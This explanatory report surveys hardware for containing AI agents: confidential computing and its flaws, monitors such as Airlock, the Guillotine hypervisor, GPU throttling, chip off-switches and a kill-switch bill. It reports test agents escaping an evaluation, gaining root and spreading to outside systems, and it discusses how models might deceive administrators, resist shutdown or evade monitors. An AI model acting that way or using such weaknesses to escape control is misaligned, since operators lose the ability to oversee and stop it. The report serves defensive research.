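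Even a well-protected network processor forwards the traffic its rules allow. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service they were supposed to use, and a network processor with the same rules would have forwarded their requests.

### Protecting users of a GPU from one another

If users take turns on a whole GPU, their data may sit in the same part of its memory, which made GPUHammer possible. Partitioning gives each user a separate share of the memory and processing blocks. This helps against a careless agent that would otherwise fill the memory or occupy the whole chip.

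GPU partitioning is weaker against a hostile agent, because the partitions still share enough hardware to leak information and carry hidden messages. It also does little to protect the host, since containers reach the same driver whether or not the GPU is divided.

Operators can keep customers from sharing a chip by dividing a server into groups of whole GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes how a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips can give separate customers groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, each with its own hardware protection. The groups still share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can use attestation to verify the state of its own GPUs, but not yet to verify the routing tables that keep the groups apart or the software that manages the switches.

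### Protecting a guest from the operator

AMD's SEV-SNP is a typical trusted execution environment for virtual machines. A separate security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The chip also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory, so that the hypervisor can't secretly swap or alter that memory. When a virtual machine pauses, the chip encrypts the contents of its registers. The security processor also measures the virtual machine's starting software and signs an attestation report.

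Asad and colleagues, whose company works on confidential computing, list the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the operator's monitoring software among the parties the design treats as untrusted. An operator would use these same tools to keep an agent under control.

SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a guest will keep running, so the operator can still use the hypervisor to stop it, starve it of processor time or cut off its network. The operator can also see how much traffic the guest sends and how much power the server draws, but can no longer read the guest's memory to find out which programs are running. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealmEye* that malware with control of the guest's kernel can hide its processes behind the same isolation that protects the guest. The Zen 5 feature that hides a guest's performance counters from the hypervisor also removes data that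 might reveal unusual activity.

A company that runs its own agents on its own servers can avoid the problem by using ordinary virtual machines. The choice is harder for a cloud provider, whose customers have good reasons to want privacy. If an agent used stolen credentials to rent a confidential virtual machine, it would get the same privacy as an honest customer.

Qu and colleagues restore some inspection by putting it in trusted firmware beneath the virtual machine. The firmware reads the guest's memory and sends encrypted results to the guest's owner. It can also choose when to scan, because a hostile hypervisor that knew the schedule could warn malware in the guest. On a simulator for Arm's version of the technology, the system detected two methods that a real piece of malware uses to hide. The system would help a company inspect an agent on a rented server, but it wouldn't help a provider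 whose customer doesn't want the inspection.

### Guarding model weights and monitors

A trusted execution environment, such as a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, helps against an agent that is outside it. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers in one virtual machine had read 127 GB of a cloud host's memory. An agent that did the same should get only encrypted data from any other virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP.

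Confidential computing is also well suited to protecting model weights. If a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation, the weights are readable only inside the protected virtual machine and its GPU. An agent that took over the host, or the scheduler that manages it, could shut the model down but would need a further attack to copy the weights.

Confidential computing has to protect both the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a design in which the GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's older H100 does not encrypt its own memory or protect its direct links to other GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. Customers also have to rely heavily on NVIDIA because the system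 is proprietary and complex. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works before they could study its security.

A monitor can benefit in the same way. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and the monitor in another. All the agent's file and network requests go through the monitor, which checks them against the user's rules. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the monitor substitutes the real ones in approved requests. An agent that took over its own virtual machine would still face these checks. If it also took over the host, it might find another route to the network, but it would not have the real credentials.

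The monitor also sends its log to an append-only ledger on another system. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger confirms the record, which adds about a quarter of a second, but file operations don't wait for confirmation. On 12 tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 with the separate monitor, and to 95.0 with the ledger as well. The increase was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. However, bulk transfers between the two virtual machines ran at half speed or less.

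These figures are estimates because no commercial processor had the Arm features the design needs, so the researchers imitated them on a small development board. Airlock also can't detect when a permitted request serves a bad purpose, and it leaves some timing channels open. The researchers suggest that a network processor could eventually do the monitor's work.

### Mior and Skyfall

In November 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks that break parts of SEV-SNP. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the access each attack needs and AMD's response.

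| | Mior | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| Access required | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), plus an attached device such as a graphics card | Control of the hypervisor |
| Effect | Can read and change a protected guest's memory, and falsify its attestation report | Can read data from a protected guest |
| AMD's first fix | Firmware for the security processor, dated 12 August | An update to the processor's internal code, dated 12 August |
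| Further firmware for server makers | Planned for December | Planned for November |

Server owners get the BIOS updates from the manufacturer of their server, so many will have to wait longer than these dates suggest.

Mior's memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor the team tested, a Zen 5 model. The team thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced a report that described a harmless virtual machine. A key service that accepted such a report could give the attacker the key for a model's weights.

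The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key after modifying the test machine to make this easier. The team believes a real attacker could succeed without the modification. According to the researchers' website, *SKYFALL*, the attack can also expose protected memory outside the guest.

Neither attack helps an agent that is still confined to an ordinary virtual machine, because it doesn't control the hypervisor. They matter once an agent has taken over the host, when the operator would be relying on SEV-SNP to protect the weights or the monitor. Skyfall is the bigger worry because it requires less access. An honest operator can use secure boot and locked firmware settings to make Mior's changes to the BIOS difficult, but a customer who distrusts the operator can't rely on that.

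Attestation can help enforce the fixes, because a report includes firmware versions. For an earlier flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum values that a verifier should accept. A key service can refuse any machine with lower values, but this also locks out servers whose manufacturers are slow to supply updates.

Intel has had similar problems with TDX, its counterpart to SEV-SNP. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in the TDX software. A third attack, DDRop, affects both companies' products, but the attacker must control the server and also attach a physical device to its memory (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). AMD regards such physical attacks as outside SEV-SNP's purpose and declined to fix one for that reason (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). Physical attacks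 are less of a concern with agents, which would need a person's help to attach anything to a server.

### An agent that tunes GPU kernels

For example, an agent that writes and speeds up GPU programs on a cluster shared by several teams needs to run its code on a real GPU and read that GPU's performance counters, but it doesn't need root on the host or control of the chip's settings. As suggested earlier, its terminal can be separate from the test server that runs its code. On that server, a second virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, and the operator could configure the rest as follows.

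| Part of the server | Setting | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPU access | One whole GPU, with the IOMMU on | A flaw in the GPU or its firmware |
| Host drivers and firmware | Secure boot on, updates only from the operator | Flaws in software with a valid signature |
| Clock frequency and power cap | Fixed by the operator | The agent can still vary power and heat through its load |
| Voltage | No access | – |
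| GPU error correction | On, with no right to turn it off | Rare errors that it can't repair |
| GPU performance counters | The agent's own programs only | Little, while nobody else uses the GPU |
| Power and temperature readings | The agent's own GPU only | Heat or delays from the rest of the server may still show |
| Network | A network processor in zero-trust mode allows code in and results out | Data hidden in the results |
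| Management controller | A separate network, with no access from the virtual machine | Undiscovered flaws |

Some of these restrictions also improve the measurements. Fixing the clock frequency, for example, lets the agent compare two versions of a program without changes in clock speed skewing the result.

The main drawback of resetting the hardware between tests is that it sits idle. Suppose each test takes 30 seconds, and resetting the GPU, restarting the virtual machine and checking the firmware takes two minutes. If the operator does this after every test, the GPU is running tests only 20% of the time. Running 20 tests from the same agent between resets raises this to 83%. The agent could leave traces from one test to the next, but that is a reasonable compromise if the operator always resets before another user gets the GPU. A company without a GPU to spare could give the agent a partition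 of a shared one instead and accept that the agent can observe something about the workloads on the other partitions.

The agent should run in an ordinary virtual machine so that the operator can inspect it. Other teams could put their models in trusted execution environments as a second line of defence.

The largest remaining risk comes from the program the agent writes. Once a team installs it on an inference server, it runs alongside the model's weights and users' data, and it could change the model's answers. The test server's settings don't apply there. A trusted execution environment wouldn't help either, since the program would be inside it, and attestation would only confirm that the server was running the approved code. Engineers still have to review the program and test it on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

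### How consistently cloud providers apply these measures

Many companies rent their GPUs, and the provider then controls much of this configuration. Between April and July 2026, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, most of them "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs). Nanos and colleagues report large differences between providers and several basic mistakes.

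The testers checked only a handful of providers for network processors left open to the server, and found at least one. Some providers had left the management controllers' network open to customers. On one cluster, the keys meant to separate customers on the internal network were wrong, and the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, including other customers'. On several providers' machines, a container flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed gave the testers root access to the underlying virtual machine. The virtual machine still separated them from other customers, though they did not try to get past it.

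One provider failed all four checks for outdated software, which covered container tools and network-card firmware, among other things. Microsoft's Azure had a good overall rating and passed some of the container checks, but it was running an NVIDIA driver below the recommended version. In the worst case, a provider shared its cluster-management software among customers and had not updated it for over two years. The testers exploited the outdated software to run code in a second account that they had rented themselves.

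SemiAnalysis sells research and promotes its own testing tool, so it has an interest in striking findings. Its article also doesn't give the share of providers that failed each test, so it can't establish how common these mistakes are. The findings still show that customers shouldn't assume a protection is on just because the hardware supports it. All the providers fixed the problems, or confirmed that they had, within 90 days.

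Large AI developers usually rent whole physical clusters and give the provider only limited access. This removes the risk from other customers on the same machines, but it makes the developer the administrator of every server. If the provider has left the network processors in their default mode, an agent that gains root on a server could reach the network processor that is supposed to restrict it.

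## What would hardware designed to contain an AI look like?

Hardware designed to contain an AI would run the model and the software that supervises it on separate processor cores, check every request the model makes to a device, and let people slow or disconnect the machine without the model's cooperation. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes the most complete public design of this kind. Researchers at Princeton have since simulated a smaller mechanism that slows a GPU instead of stopping it. Both are proposals, and no chip on sale appears to include either.

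### The attacker Guillotine assumes

Guillotine is a design for a hypervisor and the hardware beneath it. Mickens and colleagues assume that the attacker is a finished, deployed model. They worry most about a model that studies its sandbox to find a way out, and one that rewrites itself to become more capable. They trust the chip, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box that someone else will supply. They only partly trust the human administrators, because a model might persuade some of them to help it.

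Most current sandboxes surround the tool host, but Guillotine surrounds the inference server. An agent's commands would leave that server as ordinary output and run on another machine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did their damage from tool hosts and the services connected to them, so Guillotine would have recorded the agents' messages but would not have stopped the damage unless its detector flagged them. Guillotine is designed to contain a model that attacks the server it runs on, and there is no public report of such an attack.

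### Separate cores and monitored ports

On an ordinary server, a virtual machine and its hypervisor share processor cores and caches. Guillotine has separate model cores and hypervisor cores, each with their own memory and caches, and no wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. This separation is meant to prevent a model from reading the hypervisor, altering it or learning about it through a side channel. A hypervisor core can use private wires to pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase leftover traces from its circuits or cut its power.

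To stop a model from adding code to itself, the hypervisor also locks the model's memory so that no new part of it can hold executable instructions. The lock doesn't stop new programs in a language such as Python from running if an interpreter is already in memory, because the interpreter reads them as data.

Model cores can't operate any device directly. To fetch a document from a database, for example, a model core writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core checks the request, operates the network card, puts the reply in the shared area and signals back. Mickens and colleagues call such a channel a port. A filter limits how often a model core can signal, so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests. Ports prevent a model from attacking a device or its driver directly and produce a complete record of what goes in and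 out, but they don't stop a harmful request that looks reasonable.

Some side channels would remain. The model can measure how long each reply takes, which depends on what the hypervisor cores are doing. All the cores probably also share a power supply and cooling.

The hypervisor should be small enough for formal verification, and if one of its internal checks fails, the machine goes offline. It identifies itself to every computer it connects to, so that they can treat it with suspicion. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to keep models from improving one another. Two models could still leave messages on a third computer, as OpenAI's agents did on their package service.

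Before anyone loads a model, attestation would confirm that the chip and hypervisor are genuine. Inspectors would also visit regularly to look for broken seals and for new hardware, in case a model had persuaded a technician to install some.

### Seven administrators and six levels

People control Guillotine from a console with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. They can put the machine at one of six levels:

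| Level | What happens to the model | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under normal monitoring | – |
| Probation | It gets restricted inputs or outputs, extra logging, or both | Change the settings |
| Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it | Reopen the ports |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and a mechanism disconnects the power and network cables | Reconnect the cables |
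| Decapitation | As offline, but the mechanism damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and their cooling | Rebuild |

Seven administrators vote on changes. Moving to a stricter level takes three votes, and moving to a looser one takes five. The hypervisor can tighten the level by itself but can't loosen it. A model that wanted to prevent a shutdown would also have to win over five administrators, because any three could order one.

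Suppose a model has a 20% chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the others. The chance that it deceives at least five is about 0.5%. If each administrator also has a 20% chance of calling for a shutdown by mistake, the chance that at least three do is about 15%. The rule therefore allows many mistaken shutdowns in order to prevent a few mistaken releases. The 0.5% figure is probably too low, because an argument that convinces one administrator may convince others too.

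The same three votes are enough to order the machine's destruction, because the rule sets no higher threshold for irreversible levels. Raising the threshold to five votes for the last two levels would reduce safety only slightly, because the offline level already cuts the power and the network.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. A model therefore gains nothing by disconnecting the console, but a loose cable could shut down a healthy service.

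*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging a data centre, including its backup supply, harms any important non-AI computing there, and recommends keeping such computing separate from AI. Operators could also unplug only the AI servers. Neither option affects copies of the model elsewhere, so physical measures work best together with strong protection for the model's weights.

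### What researchers have built since

Mickens and colleagues did not build a prototype or measure how fast one would run, and nobody appears to have published a prototype since. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea in software or on existing kinds of hardware.

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues designed to keep a monitor safe from the agent it checks, is the design most similar to Guillotine. But Airlock relies on virtual machines and the processor's security features to separate the monitor from the agent, while Guillotine would separate them physically.

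*Governable AI* (2025) describes an experiment with something like a port. A rule in the Linux kernel let only one trusted module open a particular device, and it applied even to root. When a program playing the malicious AI tried to open the device, the kernel blocked and logged the attempt. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw could still remove the rule, which is the reason to put the barrier in hardware.

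### What it costs to put the GPU behind a port

Guillotine's ports cover GPUs as well as disks and network cards. This protects the GPU driver, a weak point of existing sandboxes, but it also adds a check to the busiest part of the server.

Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token of text and makes 1,000 requests to the GPU in that time. If each trip through a hypervisor core adds 5 microseconds, the token takes 25 milliseconds, an increase of 25%. Sending the requests in 10 bundles would reduce the added delay to 0.05 milliseconds, but a hypervisor core would then have to check 100 requests at once or check each one less closely.

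These numbers are illustrative because no real ones exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a similar proposal in which a guard processor sits between an AI chip and the rest of the machine. It finds that published work has not yet addressed the overhead of checking all the traffic.

Large models raise a harder problem because they run on several GPUs that exchange results over direct links many times for each token. Mickens and colleagues don't explain whether hypervisor cores would check this traffic. Checking it could slow the model severely, but otherwise the GPUs would have an unmonitored path between them. The hypervisor would also need its own GPU driver, and a proof that the hypervisor is correct would have to cover that driver or assume it is correct.

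Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They want regulators to require it for models that pose systemic risk, and suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that use it. Limiting the requirement to these models seems reasonable, since a company might accept a 25% slowdown when testing its most dangerous model but would be unlikely to accept one in a service with a billion users.

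### Slowing a GPU through its memory

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that would slow a model in steps while the chip keeps working. This would be a less drastic response to a suspicion than shutting the machine down. The circuits limit the GPU's memory system, and software can't reach their controls.

The Princeton team tested the idea in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chip. They simulated the matrix multiplications and attention calculations that dominate inference, sized to match those in three open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They cut various resources to as little as one eighth, or made delays up to eight times as long, and selected four limits. Three act on the L2 cache, which the whole GPU shares, and one acts on the fast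 "shared memory" inside each core.

During inference, the GPU first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the reply one token at a time (decode). The table shows how much each phase slows down at the strictest setting. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Limit | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
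| One eighth of the L2 cache's space | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Eight times the L2 cache's delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | – |
| One eighth of the L2 cache's reply rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| One eighth of the access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

About 10,000 flip-flops are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The changes also take effect quickly, since 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz (the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds appears to be an error). Reducing the cache takes longest because old data stays in the closed part until new data replaces it.

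Ma and Forzani also tried lowering clock frequencies. Slowing the connections between the GPU's parts cut prefill speed by 87%, more than any of the four limits did, but this affects every kind of work on the chip. The memory limits are more selective: six ordinary GPU programs, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, mostly lost far less speed than the language models did, though one that depends heavily on shared memory slowed down too. Switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed almost everything.

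### Why the two phases need different limits

In both phases, the GPU mainly multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent tokens. Suppose it handles M tokens together and stores each weight in two bytes. Each weight then takes part in M multiplications and M additions, so

operations per byte of weights = 2M / 2 = M

A GPU processing a 4,096-token prompt does 4,096 operations for every byte of weights it fetches. During decode, a GPU serving 128 users at once processes one new token per user, so it does only 128 operations per byte.

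During prefill, the GPU nearly always has other calculations to do while it waits for data, so a longer delay has little effect on speed. But prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so a smaller cache forces the GPU to fetch that data again from slower memory. Decode reuses little from the cache, so cache size hardly matters, but the GPU has too little other work to fill the longer waits. In simulations with different numbers of tokens, the switch from one pattern to the other came between roughly 512 and 1,024 tokens.

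An agent alternates between reading the output of its tools and writing its next command, so an operator would need a limit for each phase. Adding more limits within a phase has diminishing returns. Two limits that would each halve the speed alone usually leave more than a quarter of it together, because work delayed by one is often already delayed by the other.

The 80% figure for decode may not hold for agents with long histories. A longer cache delay has much less effect on attention, the part of decode that reads the earlier text. Attention took only a small share of the time in these simulations, but they stopped at 4,096 tokens of earlier text. The time it takes grows in proportion to that length, and agents often have far longer histories. All the results come from a simulation of one chip design that is now several generations old, though Ma and Forzani expect the same limits to work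 on newer ones.

### How a one-hour task becomes five

If a limit cuts a model's speed by a certain share, then

time with the limit = normal time / (1 − cut)

An 80% cut in speed would make a one-hour task take 1 / 0.2 = 5 hours if the limit affected the whole hour. But if an agent spends 30 minutes on decode, 10 on prefill and 20 waiting for its tools, the L2 delay alone would stretch the decode to 150 minutes and barely change the rest, so the task would take about three hours.

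The extra time could help during an incident. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC, its agents gained root on a worker node at 15:59, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If the agents had spent all the time between the alert and gaining root on inference, an automatic 80% cut in inference speed at 12:03 would have delayed root access until the next morning. A 30% cut would have delayed it until 17:40, just after the response began. The real delays would have been shorter because the agents also waited for tools and for one another.

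A slowed model can do just as much harm with a short message or a single command. An agent that controls a cluster scheduler might also regain the lost speed by spreading its work over five times as many GPUs. Ma and Forzani argue that a model could regain little speed by rewriting its own GPU programs, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware. It could switch to a smaller, faster model, but they count that as a success because the smaller model is less capable.

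### Can the detector, the trigger and the chip fail?

Neither proposal includes a way to recognise that a model is misbehaving. Guillotine would provide plenty of data for a detector, since its hypervisor can read the model's memory and all its traffic. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need progress in interpreting models, or a signal from a trusted authority. OpenAI took hours to act on its alert, so improving detection and the decisions that follow matters much more than saving microseconds in the hardware.

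A milder response than shutdown makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Shutting down all 100 would waste a lot of work and might lead staff to ignore the alarms. Slowing each one to a fifth of its speed for ten minutes while someone investigates would delay it by only eight minutes.

An agent or attacker could target the trigger itself. Ma and Forzani assume that software can't reach the controls, but an order to slow down still has to reach them. If it comes over a network, an agent that controls the network could block it. An attacker who steals the key that authenticates such orders could cancel a limit or slow down the machines that defenders are using. Guillotine's dedicated wires and heartbeats handle a blocked signal better, because a missing heartbeat leads to a shutdown.

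Both designs also depend on a chip without serious flaws, and the record of security hardware is poor. Plundervolt, Mior and Skyfall all defeated features that Intel or AMD had built to resist a privileged attacker. Simple circuits like the throttling limits should have fewer flaws than a trusted execution environment, but a simulation can't reveal a mistake in a manufactured chip. The assumption that an AI can't alter the circuits is safe for existing chips but less safe for the next generation, because agents such as AlphaEvolve already help design chips. Engineers should probably keep agents out of the design of containment circuits, or at least have people check those circuits separately.

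### Off-switches that somebody else controls

Hardware designers have also proposed off-switches that an outside authority would control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one meant mainly to stop the use of stolen or diverted chips. Thousands of small security blocks would each control some essential function of an AI chip. To keep working, a block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the block stops and the chip's results become useless. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

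*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related scheme in which a chip with an expired licence might run slowly instead of stopping.

An attacker can't defeat such a switch by blocking a signal, because the chip stops if no signal arrives. But licences are a slow way to stop an agent. Petrie recommends making them valid for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. A chip could therefore keep running for days after the authority decided to stop it, and the agents at Hugging Face needed only hours to spread.

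Owners would take on new risks. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. At $2 an hour for each GPU, an outage across 100,000 of them would waste $4.8 million a day. A compromised chip could also hide around 300 encryption keys in the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers it would have to send out. Petrie's remedies include backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that need several parties' signatures.

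Users would depend on an authority they may have no influence over. A hospital that relied on a model could lose it because of a dispute between two governments. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever holds the switch gains leverage over other countries, which many states would refuse to accept. Ideas for dividing the authority among several countries exist only in outline. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they could not help with the agents of the next few years.

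### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments could require an off-switch without requiring new chips. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

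The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The department would have to consider graduated measures, including a lower inference rate or less computing power, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies could probably comply with ordinary software, such as a command to their cluster scheduler. Such software would work against a faulty model, but perhaps not against an agent that had already taken over the scheduler. A company also couldn't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

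The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, such as interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, so it could not destroy the only copies, as Guillotine's last level might.

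The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this, and adds that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the bill would have applied, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and because some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Lawmakers could settle the question by covering any test that affects outside systems.

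Supporters argue that the government needs a clear procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that businesses could suddenly lose a model they rely on. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might resist by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch.

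At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
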